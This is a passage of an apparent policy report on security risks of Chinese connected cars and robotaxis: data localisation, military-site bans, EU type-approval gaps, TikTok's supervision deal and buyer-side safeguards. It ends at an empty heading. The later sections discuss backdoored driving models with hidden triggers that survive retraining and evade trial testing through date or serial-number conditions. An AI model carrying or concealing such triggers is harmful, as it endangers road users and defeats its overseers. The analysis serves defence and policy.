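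The restrictions soon reached civilian places. *Smartphones on Wheels*, a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw (Uznańska, 2025), lists restrictions at government buildings, some airports and motorways, and places that Xi Jinping was due to visit. In 2022 the police announced a two-month ban on Teslas in Beidaihe, the seaside district where party leaders hold a summer retreat. Owners could not even drive through, which Fortune (2022) took as a sign that officials worried more about images of buildings and license plates than about drivers' privacy. The next year Chengdu ordered similar limits before a visit by Xi, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2023).

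For months, a sign at Yueyang airport in Hunan barred Teslas from the car park. Airport police explained that the cars have a mode that films their surroundings after the owner walks away. Tesla does offer such a mode, as protection against thieves and vandals.

A parked car in that mode can record who enters a building and when, and data from a whole fleet can reveal more than any single camera. China's Standardization Administration has warned that cars gather geographic data over wide areas and long periods, which an adversary could use to assess military sites and study patterns of activity. Even without images, more traffic around a barracks at night or more charging at nearby stations might be a sign of mobilization. The agency said foreign brands in particular bring "potential and incalculable security risks", much as American officials say of Chinese brands.

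### Keeping the data in China

Beijing turned these worries into rules within months. It issued its provisions on automotive data on 16 August 2021, and they took effect on 1 October, according to The National Law Review's *A Brief Analysis of Several Provisions on the Security Management*. They define "important data" as data that could harm national security, the public interest or people's legitimate rights if somebody leaked it or tampered with it, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains. Uznańska lists these categories:

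- geographic data, and the movements of people and vehicles, around military zones, defense industry sites and government offices
- traffic volumes, logistics and other signs of economic activity
- the operation of charging networks
- video from outside cameras that shows faces or license plates
- personal data about more than 100,000 people

Carmakers must store important data inside China. According to Pillsbury, a company that needs to send some of it abroad must first pass a security assessment by the regulator and must report every year on how it manages its data. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it had set up a data center in China for all the data from cars it sold on the mainland, and it completed one in Shanghai that October, according to 林 (2026) in *特斯拉V14在华开启推送，FSD这次终于来了？*, an article for Tencent's car news service.

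The limits on mapping are even stricter. Chinese officials treat a car's sensor readings as surveying, so foreign carmakers need a Chinese partner with a surveying license. In April 2024 Bloomberg reported that Tesla had turned to the Chinese internet company Baidu for mapping and navigation. Under secrecy rules that Uznańska quotes, map data can be a state secret even if it shows no military zone, as long as it is accurate to within ten meters and covers more than 25 continuous square kilometers. A few cars with good sensors could probably collect that much data in a week of ordinary driving.

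In 2023 the Standardization Administration complained that China had no mandatory standards for how cars handle such data. On 28 September 2026 it issued two, which take effect in October 2027, according to the online guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). A draft mandatory standard on vehicle data in general is open for comment until 19 December.

Also in April 2024, Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y appeared on an official list of cars that had passed data-security checks. Tesla was the first foreign company on it. China's automobile industry association and its national computer emergency response team had tested whether the cars:

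- blurred faces and license plates in video from outside the car
- processed data from the cabin inside the car
- collected no cabin data unless the driver allowed it
- told people clearly what they collected

These requirements are mostly privacy tests. A car passes the first if it detects 90 percent of faces and license plates, but a video with every face blurred would still show the layout of a military base. A fifth requirement, added in 2025, is more relevant to spying because it limits a sensor's range and resolution to what is necessary for its function.

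Tesla said it wanted the certificate so that its cars could enter more places. Uznańska writes that the informal restrictions applied "until recently", but officials seldom published them, so outsiders cannot easily tell which still apply. There is no public sign that the military has lifted its own ban.

### The delay to Tesla's driving software

Tesla trains its driving software on video from customers' cars. Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send training video abroad, and that the American government would not let it train the software in China. Tesla had instead used videos of Chinese streets that it found on the internet.

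On 25 February 2025 Tesla released a city-driving feature to Chinese owners who had bought its "Full Self-Driving" package, which despite its name is driver assistance. It began a month-long free trial in March but paused it early. Tesla soon suspended the rollout pending regulatory approval and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving at the regulators' request, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026). Musk then predicted full approval in February or March 2026, and Tesla's finance chief later hoped for approval in the third quarter.

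By August 2026, rumors were circulating that Tesla had closed the Shanghai data center that supports its Full Self-Driving software. A company insider denied them, according to TechNode's *Tesla insider says reports of Shanghai FSD data center shutdown are untrue* (2026). Tesla also reported the claims to the police. However, *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China* (Lambert, 2026) notes that China was missing from Tesla's list of 12 markets for the software.

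Tesla began sending out a much fuller version on 4 December 2026. It can handle intersections, roundabouts and motorway ramps under supervision, but the driver must take over at toll stations, according to TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026). Only some models with Tesla's AI4 computer can get it. The system is still Level 2, and TechNode cautions that the release does not prove that regulators have granted the broader approval Musk hopes for in December.

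While Tesla waited, BYD and brands backed by Huawei expanded their city-driving features. Tesla's Chinese sales fell 15 percent in the first ten months of 2026, while all electric-car sales in the country fell 4.7 percent. The delay may explain only part of Tesla's decline, but it shows how a security rule can protect domestic companies. Beijing makes the same complaint about American rules. But China's data rules also apply to Chinese companies, and BYD, Nio and Geely all went through the same checks as Tesla.

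### Approved updates and compulsory connections

Chinese regulators also control what software a carmaker may send to cars it has already sold. In a notice days after Tesla's February 2025 launch, they told carmakers to register over-the-air updates with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology before releasing them. An update that changes important safety characteristics or adds automated driving needs further approval. Officials can therefore hold back an update they dislike. Checking that the file sent to the cars matches the paperwork is much harder, as Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment learned.

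China's mandatory national standard for driver assistance will take effect on 1 January 2027. It covers single-lane, multi-lane and navigation-based systems, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). Kong (2026) reports in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban* that newly approved models with driver assistance will also have to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management, which in practice requires a connection.

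It is unclear how much remote management the standard requires. The ministry's announcement, carried in 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), covers data recording and the maker's responsibility for safety but doesn't mention connectivity or remote management. The requirement might be modest, such as the ability to switch off a faulty feature remotely. It would still affect most of the market, since 70 percent of new passenger cars in China in 2026 have this kind of driver assistance, according to the ministry.

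The standard matters abroad because carmakers prefer to design one set of electronics for many countries. An exported Chinese car will probably contain the modem and remote-management software required in China, perhaps disabled by a setting that the maker can change. Finding such software in a car in Oslo or Warsaw would be poor evidence of a plot against Norway or Poland, since the maker would have needed it to sell the car in China. But the car's owner would be just as exposed, whatever the maker's reason for including it. The same applies to Teslas exported from Shanghai.

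A foreign regulator should also check where a car sends its monitoring data. In 2018 the Associated Press reported that electric cars in China, including Teslas, were sending their location and other data to government-backed monitoring centers. A car exported from China has no legitimate need to send data to those centers, and a test of its network traffic could show whether the maker had left that function on.

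### Israeli, Polish and British military sites

Israel's armed forces banned Chinese-made cars from their bases in August 2025, citing possible leaks through sensors and cameras, according to an Army Radio report in JNS's *IDF bans Chinese cars from bases to prevent data leaks*. Calcalist's *IDF bans Chinese vehicles from bases amid espionage fears* reports that a parking restriction at one signals base grew to include all electric vehicles. This makes little sense as a defense against cameras, since gasoline cars have them too.

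The Israeli military had leased Chinese cars, mostly seven-seat Cherys, to officers with large families since 2022. It had modified the cars to remove the risk, but later decided that this "sterilization" was not enough and began taking them back, according to Calcalist's *IDF to remove hundreds of Chinese-made vehicles over espionage fears*. Calcalist reports about 600 cars and Israel Hayom (2025) about 700. Officials told Israel Hayom that some Chinese cars send data to outside servers, and that sometimes even the local importer cannot control this. Israel Hayom (2025) reported the next day that the Chinese embassy rejected the spying allegation.

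Poland announced its ban on 17 February 2026. It keeps Chinese-made vehicles out of protected military facilities and forbids staff to connect work phones to such cars, according to Notes from Poland (2026). The general staff cited a risk analysis of the "potential possibility" of cars gathering data uncontrollably. Help Net Security's *Poland restricts Chinese-made cars at protected military sites* reports that the ban does not cover military hospitals, libraries or the army's own vehicles. A Chinese car may also enter if its owner disables specified functions and meets the site's other rules, according to Reuters' *Poland bars Chinese-made cars from military sites over data security fears* (2026). When the plan became public in January, China's foreign ministry called on Poland to stop abusing the concept of national security.

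Britain has no general ban on Chinese cars at military sites. Uznańska reports that some defense organizations restrict electric vehicles near selected sites, and that the Ministry of Defence reportedly warned staff against sensitive conversations in cars. The Russian state broadcaster RT, in *Британский спецназ запретил въезд китайских электромобилей на базу из-за шпионажа* (2026), summarizes a July 2026 Telegraph report that the special forces base at Poole had barred Chinese-made electric cars for fear that their sensors could gather intelligence.

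Germany and Austria have tried to avoid singling out Chinese brands in their newer policies. German officials told reporters in November 2026 that their limits apply to connected cars in general and that local security officers decide site by site, although Der Spiegel reported that internal lists name Chinese models (Potter, in *Germany Restricts BYD, Nio And Geely Cars At Military Sites*). Austria plans to bar cars whose data is stored outside Europe, including Teslas, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Austria bans all Chinese cars, Teslas from entering military bases*. This test resembles China's. But an Austrian spokesman also justified barring Volvos by their Chinese ownership, which doesn't show where their data goes. Israel's ban doesn't cover Volvos, even those made in China.

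None of these governments has published proof that a Chinese car sent secrets from a base, so carmakers have had no specific finding to answer, and most public replies have come from Chinese diplomats. The best public evidence concerns ordinary driving. Tor Indstøy, who later helped Ruter test its buses, found that about 90 percent of one Chinese electric car's outgoing communications went to China, including voice commands and location data. A car whose maker keeps its servers in China would send data there even without any spying, but that data could include a record of the car's visits to a base. Rental cars also stored footage during a military exercise in Norway, but nobody has shown that it reached Beijing, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Electric Vehicles Pose Growing Espionage Threat To US Military Bases Overseas* (2026).

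The evidence is thin, but a soldier who has to park outside and walk loses only a few minutes a day, and a government can reasonably impose that on suspicion alone. It would need much better evidence to stop the soldier from buying the car.

### Data at home, keys abroad

China admits Tesla's cars but keeps their data in China and bars them from sensitive places. This works fairly well at stopping data from being taken abroad, since regulators can record the cars' network traffic, inspect the data center and question its staff under local law. The main weakness is remote access, because storing the data in Shanghai protects it only if nobody at the American head office can log in. Chinese regulators also worry that a company could analyze the data in China and send only the conclusions abroad.

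A ban at the gate also does not stop cars on the public road outside from filming the entrance. In 2024, a Chinese standards body proposed a more flexible solution, a "one-click stop" that turns off all outward-facing sensors and lights a lamp on the car's exterior to show guards they are off. However, the carmaker writes the software that controls the lamp, and a dishonest one could light it while the cameras kept recording. A cover over each lens would be cheaper and easier to check.

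These measures do much less to prevent remote control. A Tesla that stores its data in Shanghai and parks outside the barracks still accepts any update signed with Tesla's key. Keeping cars off military sites would also help little if the company disabled its cars in a crisis, because most of them would be on ordinary roads. Chinese officials recognize the danger, and guidance from Shenzhen warns that somebody could take over connected cars. The city's technical standard calls for cars to verify the source of commands and updates, but those sent by Tesla itself would pass this check.

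Chinese rules bar Tesla from sending unregistered updates, and its Shanghai factory gives it a strong reason to obey them. That factory may be China's best protection against remote sabotage, since Beijing could seize it the same day. Most countries that import Chinese cars have no comparable Chinese asset to seize.

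## Chinese robotaxis abroad and European vehicle certification

Robotaxis, which are Level 4 cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, depend on their developers much more than private cars do. A private car can go for weeks without contacting its maker, but a robotaxi needs remote staff to help it out of trouble, and no driver can brake if its software goes wrong. The main Chinese developers are Baidu (whose service is called Apollo Go), WeRide and Pony.ai. The American connected-vehicle rule keeps them out of the United States, but they have expanded in the Gulf and Europe.

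### Where the cars run

WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October 2026, according to its third-quarter results, *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). About 600 were in the Middle East, up from about 400 three months earlier. The European projects are much smaller and mostly still trials.

| Place | Developer and partners | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi and Dubai | WeRide, Uber | Commercial rides with no staff in the car |
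| Furttal, near Zurich | WeRide, Swiss Federal Railways | Open to the public |
| Zurich | WeRide, Uber | Planned for late 2026 |
| Madrid | WeRide, Uber, AVOMO | Testing and mapping; service planned by the end of 2026 |
| Eastern Switzerland | Baidu, PostBus | Testing with safety staff aboard |
| London | Baidu, Lyft, Uber | Testing with safety staff aboard; public rides planned for 2027 |

Iamo, the Furttal service, is the first in Switzerland that anyone can book, according to Le News' *Switzerland’s first robotaxi takes to the road* (2026). In November 2025, the Swiss Federal Roads Office permitted WeRide to drive there without staff. It also backs the Uber service, which still needed regulatory clearance when the companies announced it in June, as Gasgoo's *Zurich Gives Green Light to Robotaxis* (2026) reports.

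Baidu and its Swiss partner PostBus, the post office's bus company, have a permit covering 80 square kilometers, according to IT之家's *百度萝卜快跑获瑞士L4级自动驾驶许可，2027年推公众服务* (2026). 财闻's *百度与PostBus获准在瑞士东部推出自动驾驶出租车服务* (2026) reports that Baidu hopes to remove the safety staff in early 2027. Baidu has also been testing in the London borough of Brent since 28 July. EconoTimes' *Lyft and Baidu Target 2027 for Apollo Go Robotaxi Rides in London* (2026) reports that public rides there depend on approval and have no confirmed date.

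The companies' permit announcements can be misleading. WeRide calls its September 2026 permit from Spain's traffic authority the country's first national operating license for a Level 4 passenger car, but by its own description the permit authorizes testing and lets mapping begin in the Madrid region. Services can also disappear from later coverage. WeRide began offering rides in Riyadh in October 2025, but the city is missing from the list of its robotaxi services in 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026), an article on WeRide's third-quarter results.

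Baidu and Pony.ai have also signed agreements in the Gulf. In 2025 Baidu agreed with Dubai's transport authority to deploy 1,000 cars by 2028, and Pony.ai announced plans for Dubai and Qatar. That year Pony.ai also obtained a permit to test in Luxembourg with Emile Weber, a local bus company. These were statements of intent, so they are a poor guide to how many cars are on the road.

The United Arab Emirates does not treat China as an adversary, so it has no reason to see the Chinese robotaxi companies in Abu Dhabi as suppliers from a rival country. The American forces at Al Dhafra air base, outside the city, may see them that way.

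### Who controls what

Suppose someone in Madrid orders a WeRide car through Uber. Uber's app forwards the request, and the car plans a route on a detailed map that WeRide's vehicles made earlier. The driving model turns sensor readings into steering and braking. If the car encounters a situation it cannot resolve, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, it typically stops and sends live images to a support center. A person there answers a question or suggests a path, and the car's software does the driving. The developer can later use recordings of difficult moments to train a new version of the model, which reaches the fleet as an over-the-air update.

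WeRide says that abroad it concentrates on the driving technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the cars and handle the other operations. Monika (2026) reports in *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* that AVOMO will run the Madrid fleet and Uber will find the passengers. Under a similar plan for London, Lyft will oversee bookings and daily operations, and Baidu will supply its RT6 cars and technical support.

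| Part of the service | Who controls it | What its controller could do under orders |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model | The developer | Train in a hidden trigger |
| Detailed maps | Apparently the developer | Pass on a precise survey of the city |
| Remote support | WeRide for its own cars; Baidu's role in London is unclear | Watch live video, give bad instructions or stop answering |
| Updates | Not disclosed; presumably the developer | Change how every car behaves |
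| Stored video | Not disclosed | Hand it to an intelligence agency |
| Cars and depots | The local partner | Keep the fleet off the road |
| Bookings | Uber or Lyft | Reveal who traveled where |

The local partners have therefore taken over the parts that need the most money and staff, but not the ones an attacker would most want. Because they control the depots, they can still keep hundreds of cars parked if they suspect a bad update, which nobody could do if the cars belonged to hundreds of private owners.

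As far as public reports show, neither WeRide nor Baidu has said who holds the keys used to sign software updates for the European cars, which country the remote staff work in, or where the video is stored and who can open it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether someone in Guangzhou can watch live video of a street in Madrid. The companies may have told regulators privately.

Robotaxis usually need maps accurate to a few centimeters, and these maps deserve more attention than they get. China can treat a precise map as a state secret once it covers a certain area, and Baidu's Swiss zone is more than three times that size. Chinese officials would be very unlikely to let a foreign company make and keep such a map of a Chinese district, though Switzerland may reasonably be less concerned about maps of its streets.

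Robotaxis rely on remote support, which also makes them harder to isolate than Ruter's buses, which still have a driver when their modems are disconnected. A robotaxi that loses its connection may finish the trip or pull over, but it will eventually need help that remote staff cannot provide. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many cars belonging to the American company Waymo stopped in the road while they waited for remote staff to confirm what to do. A developer that withdrew its support staff on a government's orders might cause similar jams without sending any malicious code.

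A developer could also go out of business. According to 凤凰网, WeRide's cash and similar assets fell from 7.13 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 4.66 billion (about $700 million) nine months later. At that rate the money would last about 17 more months, although some of the spending may not recur and the company's finance chief says it has enough for more than four years. If WeRide went bankrupt, its partners would own hundreds of cars that they could not update or supervise. But more than 90 percent of its robotaxi revenue comes from abroad, so it would lose nearly all of that business if anyone caught it sabotaging a foreign city.

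### What an assessor examines

European countries rely on type approval, the official certification that a vehicle model meets safety and security requirements. They do not normally ask who could give the carmaker orders. Once one EU country has approved a model, all the others must accept it. Two United Nations regulations cover the software. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to run a cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks over the vehicle's life. Regulation 156 requires a similar system for software updates.

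The assessor works for a national authority or for a testing company that the authority has appointed. The procedure is roughly this:

1. The assessor reviews how the manufacturer identifies threats, tests its defenses, supervises its suppliers and responds to attacks. A certificate for these procedures lasts up to three years.
2. For each model, the manufacturer submits a risk analysis and explains its protection against each threat in a standard list, such as a forged update or a false sensor signal.
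3. The assessor tests a sample of these protections on a real vehicle, concentrating on the highest risks.
4. Under Regulation 156, the assessor checks that the manufacturer can say which software each car runs, protects updates from tampering and has a safe fallback if an installation fails.
5. After approval, the manufacturer reports on attacks at least once a year. It must also judge whether each update affects a function that the authority approved, and go back to the authority if it does.

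These rules are a sensible response to hackers. In 2015 two researchers took remote control of a car's steering and brakes, and the manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. If a manufacturer follows both regulations, its cars should be much harder to attack this way, and it should be able to fix them quickly if an attack succeeds.

But the manufacturer carries out nearly every step, and the assessor checks that it does so properly. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, defines a risk as the potential that a threat will "exploit vulnerabilities of a vehicle" and so harm an organization or a person. A manufacturer that sends its own cars a harmful update doesn't need to exploit a vulnerability. The list of threats includes employees who abuse their access, but the defense against them is supervision by the company, which doesn't help if the head of the company gives the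 order.

Suppose a government told a robotaxi developer to stop its cars on Madrid's ring road on a certain morning. The engineers could write the update, test it, record its version number, sign it and send it out with a fallback in case the installation failed, all while following almost all of Regulation 156. They would have to lie only about whether the update changed an approved function, and the authority would probably have no independent way to check. The records would help investigators afterward if the company had kept them honestly and was willing to hand them over.

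Volkswagen's diesel cars passed European type approval with software that cheated on emissions tests, even though that software consisted of readable instructions. A poisoned driving model would be harder to detect, because an assessor would see a file of weights instead of readable instructions, along with good test scores and well-organized documents.

In 2022 the EU added rules for fully driverless vehicles made in small numbers, covering testing, cybersecurity, data recording and incident reporting. The European Commission promised in its *Industrial Action Plan for the European automotive sector* (2025) to extend approval to unlimited numbers by 2026. The Madrid project runs under a national testing scheme, and Switzerland and Britain, which are outside the EU, issue their own permits. Each of these governments could therefore ask about keys, staff and foreign orders without waiting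 for the EU. Whether any of them has done so is not public.

### The EU's risk assessment

EU officials have described the gap. The *EU Coordinated Risk Assessment* (2026) covers connected and automated vehicles. The NIS Cooperation Group, a body of national cybersecurity officials, completed it on 30 January with the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency. National experts proposed 107 risks and scored each for impact and likelihood. The 14 highest-scoring risks all had "critical" impact and "medium" likelihood.

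The group judged that type approval, if properly applied, addresses ten of the 14. One of the other four is an attack on charging equipment. The remaining three all involve a hostile government:

- It forces a vehicle manufacturer to hide malicious hardware or software in its products, or to send malicious updates.
- It forces a major supplier, such as a maker of sensors or control computers, to do the same.
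- It tampers with the training of a driving system, so that the car misreads the road in particular situations abroad or becomes a weapon on command.

The first two also arose with the buses, and the third describes the hidden triggers that researchers have planted in the laboratory. The group knew of no recorded attack on a car's driving model, and said one would be hard to prove or attribute. It found that a supplier's direct access to its vehicles bypasses many of the controls in type approval. Experts also noted that the manufacturer itself verifies the content of updates.

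The scores deserve some skepticism because they rest on the experts' judgment, not on a record of incidents. The group calls sabotage by a coerced supplier a "black swan" and "not highly likely", which fits poorly with a score of medium. It also writes that a European bus operator found an undisclosed function for stopping a bus remotely, but the operator, Ruter, had only inferred that Yutong could stop the bus. The experts gave spying a lower impact score because the data collection is already happening, which is an odd reason to consider it less harmful.

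However, anyone can confirm the criticism of type approval by reading the two regulations, so it doesn't depend on the scores. The group's point about data is also sound. EU privacy law restricts the export of personal data, but much of what a vehicle gathers, such as traffic flows and technical measurements, may not be personal. The group recommends guidelines for keeping sensitive data of this kind in Europe, "based on reciprocity", which would mean treating Chinese companies somewhat as China treats Tesla.

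The assessment's main recommendation is that the Commission and member states find "proportionate measures" to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, especially for driving computers, communications and any control system that accepts remote updates. Such measures would cover almost everything a robotaxi developer supplies, but the assessment is only advice. The Commission published it on 13 February with general recommendations on technology suppliers, according to its *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke already advises companies to map their suppliers and review their contracts.

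As of early December 2026, the EU had no binding restriction on automated driving technology from high-risk countries. Bird & Bird's *The "China–free" automotive myth* explains that EU law does not ban car technology by country of origin, and that the closest precedent is the 5G toolbox, which let each member state decide whether to exclude suppliers. The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act could change this, but it was still under negotiation. DGAP, a German foreign policy think tank, wants the EU to consider who controls a supplier, and warns that European industry may lobby for loopholes on grounds of cost.

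Political pressure grew during the autumn. On 4 November more than a dozen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether BYD's cars were a security threat and should be excluded from public purchases, according to AsiaOne's *EU lawmakers push for bloc to assess security threat from BYD cars* (2026). The American military had banned the cars from Kadena air base in Japan in October, without giving details. The EU's new trade package on China of 8 December covered connected cars, among other subjects, according to Euronews' *What's in the EU's new China trade package* (2026).

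The British government has said less in public. It has adopted the two UN regulations. It was reassured that Yutong's buses are updated in a workshop, but this would hardly work for robotaxis, because their developers may want to correct a driving error across the fleet overnight. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company responsible for a self-driving car must be of good repute and financially sound. Ministers might be able to use that test to assess a supplier's exposure to foreign orders, though the test doesn't explicitly cover this.

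### Why governments let them in

Officials who favor these services mostly argue from transport and industrial policy. The NIS Cooperation Group itself lists fewer accidents from human error, smoother traffic and lower emissions as possible benefits. About 20,000 people die on EU roads each year. If robotaxis are safer than human drivers, the deaths caused by delaying them are more certain than the harm from an attack that may never happen. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in 2025 that autonomous vehicles had to get onto Europe's roads faster, according to Auto Express' *Europe proposes big push on self-driving vehicles*. She was promoting a European industry, but common rules for testing and approval would also help Chinese companies that are ready to use them.

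Chinese robotaxis also have a price advantage. Baidu said in 2024 that its RT6 cost less than $30,000, which is cheap for a car with a full set of sensors. A low price matters most in places like eastern Switzerland, where a bus with a paid driver may carry only a few people. The climate argument is weaker because robotaxis, though usually electric, drive empty between trips, and cheap rides may attract people who would otherwise take a train. They help most when a public transport company uses them to bring passengers to its stations.

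Rhodium Group, a research firm, found that imports of Chinese cars were still accelerating a year and a half after the EU put duties on Chinese-made electric cars, while member states disagreed about further protection. Carmakers that fear this competition would benefit commercially from security rules that exclude Chinese cars, and cities that want cheap transport have a reason to play down the security risk, but these motives are not evidence of whether the risk is real.

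Europe could still have robotaxis if it excluded the Chinese companies. In London, Waymo and the British company Wayve also plan driverless services, so Britain could refuse Baidu and still learn whether the technology saves lives. But American companies would probably take much of the Chinese companies' place. A government worried about depending on Washington would have to ask Waymo who holds its signing keys and where its remote staff work, because type approval would not provide that information for Waymo either.

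## Safeguards that leave the foreign software in place

A city that wants driverless vehicles from a supplier in a rival country can put its own people and equipment between the supplier and the vehicles. The most elaborate attempt at this so far involves TikTok, a phone app created by the Chinese company ByteDance and used by about 170 million Americans.

### TikTok under American supervision

American officials feared that Beijing could make ByteDance hand over Americans' data or change which videos they saw. In August 2022, after long negotiations, TikTok made the government a final offer. The D.C. Circuit's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), a federal appeals court's ruling on TikTok, lists these main terms:

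- A separate American subsidiary would run the app's security, and the government would approve its key managers.
- ByteDance could see Americans' personal data only under strict limits, though public posts and some technical data could still go to it.
- The American software company Oracle would store the data and inspect the source code, finishing its first review within 180 days.
- The government could order a temporary shutdown if TikTok ran unreviewed code or broke the rules on personal data.

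TikTok also said that Oracle would compile the app from the inspected code and deliver it to the app stores. This would have avoided the problem that Huawei's inspectors in Banbury couldn't solve, because an inspector who builds the program doesn't have to prove afterward that it matches the source.

Officials still rejected the offer because some data would have continued to flow to China, ByteDance's executives would have kept control over the American business, and the government doubted it could detect violations. The code review also looked unmanageable. Markey (2026), a Democratic senator, recalled in a letter to TikTok's American company that a Justice Department official had put the code at two billion lines and cited an Oracle estimate that reviewing it would take three years. To finish in 180 days, Oracle would have had to review about 11 million lines a day while ByteDance's engineers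 kept writing more.

Officials thought that even a perfect review of TikTok's code would not be enough. TikTok has ordinary commercial tools for promoting and suppressing videos, and their code is the same whether staff use them to sell shoes or to hide news of a protest.

TikTok carried out parts of the plan voluntarily, but daily work undermined the separation. Former employees told Fortune (2024) that the American security unit had its own messaging system in an Oracle data center but usually used a version that ByteDance controlled in China, because colleagues elsewhere couldn't join the American one.

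In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance gave up control of its American operations. A federal appeals court upheld it that December. The government admitted it had no specific intelligence that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, though it knew ByteDance had responded to Chinese demands for censorship elsewhere. The judges treated the adequacy of Oracle's review as a matter of judgment and deferred to the government, so they didn't have to decide whether the review would work.

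### The 2026 joint venture

In January 2026 a new joint venture took over TikTok's American app. Silver Lake, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX together hold 45 percent, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion. Under the 2024 law, a stake of 20 percent would have counted as foreign control.

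ByteDance licenses to the venture the recommendation algorithm, which chooses each user's videos. In an announcement carried by Silver Lake, the venture promised to retrain the algorithm on American users' data, keep it in Oracle's cloud and continue reviewing source code with Oracle's help. TikTok's global company still runs advertising and e-commerce on the American app, according to the trade publication Retail TouchPoints.

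This looks a lot like the plan officials rejected in 2022, but with different owners. The law also forbids cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm. A spokesperson for the House committee on China told Fortune (2025) that sharing an algorithm would not comply, but President Trump determined that the deal did. Retraining is also not necessarily a strong protection. In the robot experiments on hidden triggers, retraining on clean data left most of one planted behavior intact.

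The public has little evidence about whether the safeguards work. The Office of Legal Counsel relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel to describe them. It concluded that the ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied, and the White House budget director lifted the ban on 10 August (Vought 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*). In May, Markey had complained that the venture had disclosed little about the code review or the retraining. Oracle also owns part of the company whose code it checks. Huawei owned the Banbury centre, but an oversight board led by British intelligence published the centre's failures every year.

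A former TikTok employee alleges in the *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) that the venture still has a deep working relationship with ByteDance. The claim is untested, and the plaintiffs had invested in TikTok's competitors. Congress has not received answers either. *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (Rozen, 2026) reported plans for a hearing on 15 September. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), citing the American news site The Information, TikTok pulled out of an earlier session, and a House committee has scheduled a public roundtable for 15 December.

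As far as public documents show, nobody independent of the venture has confirmed that reviewers have read all the code or that Americans' phones run the same code the reviewers read.

### Why a vehicle is harder to supervise

TikTok's algorithm runs in data centers, where Oracle can monitor and replace it in one place. A driverless shuttle carries its driving model on board, and hundreds of copies may be on the road. A phone also gives its owner some protection from an app, because Apple or Google wrote the operating system that controls whether the app can use the camera. In a shuttle, the rival supplier may have written the operating system and chosen the camera too.

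Shutting down an app is also much safer than shutting down a fleet of vehicles. A day without TikTok annoys its users, but 200 shuttles that stop where they are may block ambulances, and one of them may be on a railway crossing.

But dangerous driving is easier to define than propaganda. A small, independent computer can enforce a rule against driving into solid objects, whereas nobody can write a reliable rule for spotting political manipulation in a video feed.

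### Holding back updates

A buyer can require its own signature on every update as well as the supplier's. The car industry already has a suitable design, Uptane, which American researchers developed to protect vehicle updates from hackers. One server holds the approved software and another tells each vehicle what to install. The vehicle installs a file only if signed information from both servers matches. Carmakers normally control both servers, but a buyer could run the one that gives the instructions and hold its signing key.

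The buyer's engineers may be unable to tell whether an update is harmful, but their signing key lets them control when it is installed. In a crisis they can refuse to sign any updates. They also keep a copy of every file, which investigators could examine later. The signature has to cover maps, settings and the driving model's weights as well as ordinary code, since a supplier can change a vehicle's behavior through any of them.

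Requiring the buyer's signature on each update as well as the supplier's may not protect the vehicle if the supplier wrote the code that checks the signatures, because that code may contain a way around the buyer's key. Engineers can test the code by sending an update with only the supplier's signature, but a rejection wouldn't rule out a hidden exception. Checking signatures on a separate chip that the buyer programs would be safer, as long as every route to the vehicle's memory passes through that chip.

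Before signing an update for the whole fleet, the buyer can try it on a few vehicles. Suppose ten shuttles run a new version for 14 days, and a fault has a 1 percent chance of appearing in each shuttle each day. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 76 percent. A fault that stops every shuttle at once would be obvious within minutes.

A supplier could send clean software to the test shuttles and a harmful version to the rest, but the buyer can prevent this by signing one file for all vehicles. That file could still contain hidden code that spares vehicles with certain serial numbers or waits until a date after the trial ends. Engineers could look for date triggers by setting a shuttle's clock forward, but they would also have to keep it indoors and feed it false satellite signals. They could not test every place, object or signal that might act as a trigger.

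### A gateway with a list of permitted destinations

A network gateway is a small computer between the vehicle's modem and everything else on board. It discards any message whose address is not on a list of permitted addresses. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, published a format for such lists in 2019 as RFC 8520. A device's maker lists the servers the device needs to reach, and the owner's network turns that list into blocking rules.

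Restricting a device to a list of permitted connections works well for a light bulb that criminals have hijacked, because a bulb has no reason to contact a bank. It offers little protection from the maker, who writes the list. A buyer worried about the supplier has to write its own list, with only the connections that the vehicle demonstrably needs.

Permitted connections can still carry stolen data. If the supplier's staff help stranded shuttles by watching live video, the gateway has to let that video through. The buyer could route the video through its own server and open the connection only after a shuttle sends a help request, or it could employ local staff and keep the video in the country.

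Limiting how much data the shuttle can send also helps. At the rate researchers recorded from Unitree's humanoid, status reports would add up to about 1.3 megabytes a day. A daily limit of two megabytes would let them through and block any useful amount of video. But the remaining 0.7 megabytes could hold a few photographs or a full day's record of where the shuttle went.

A second, hidden modem would simply go around the gateway, so buyers need to open a sample of vehicles and measure their radio signals.

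### A safety controller and a physical stop

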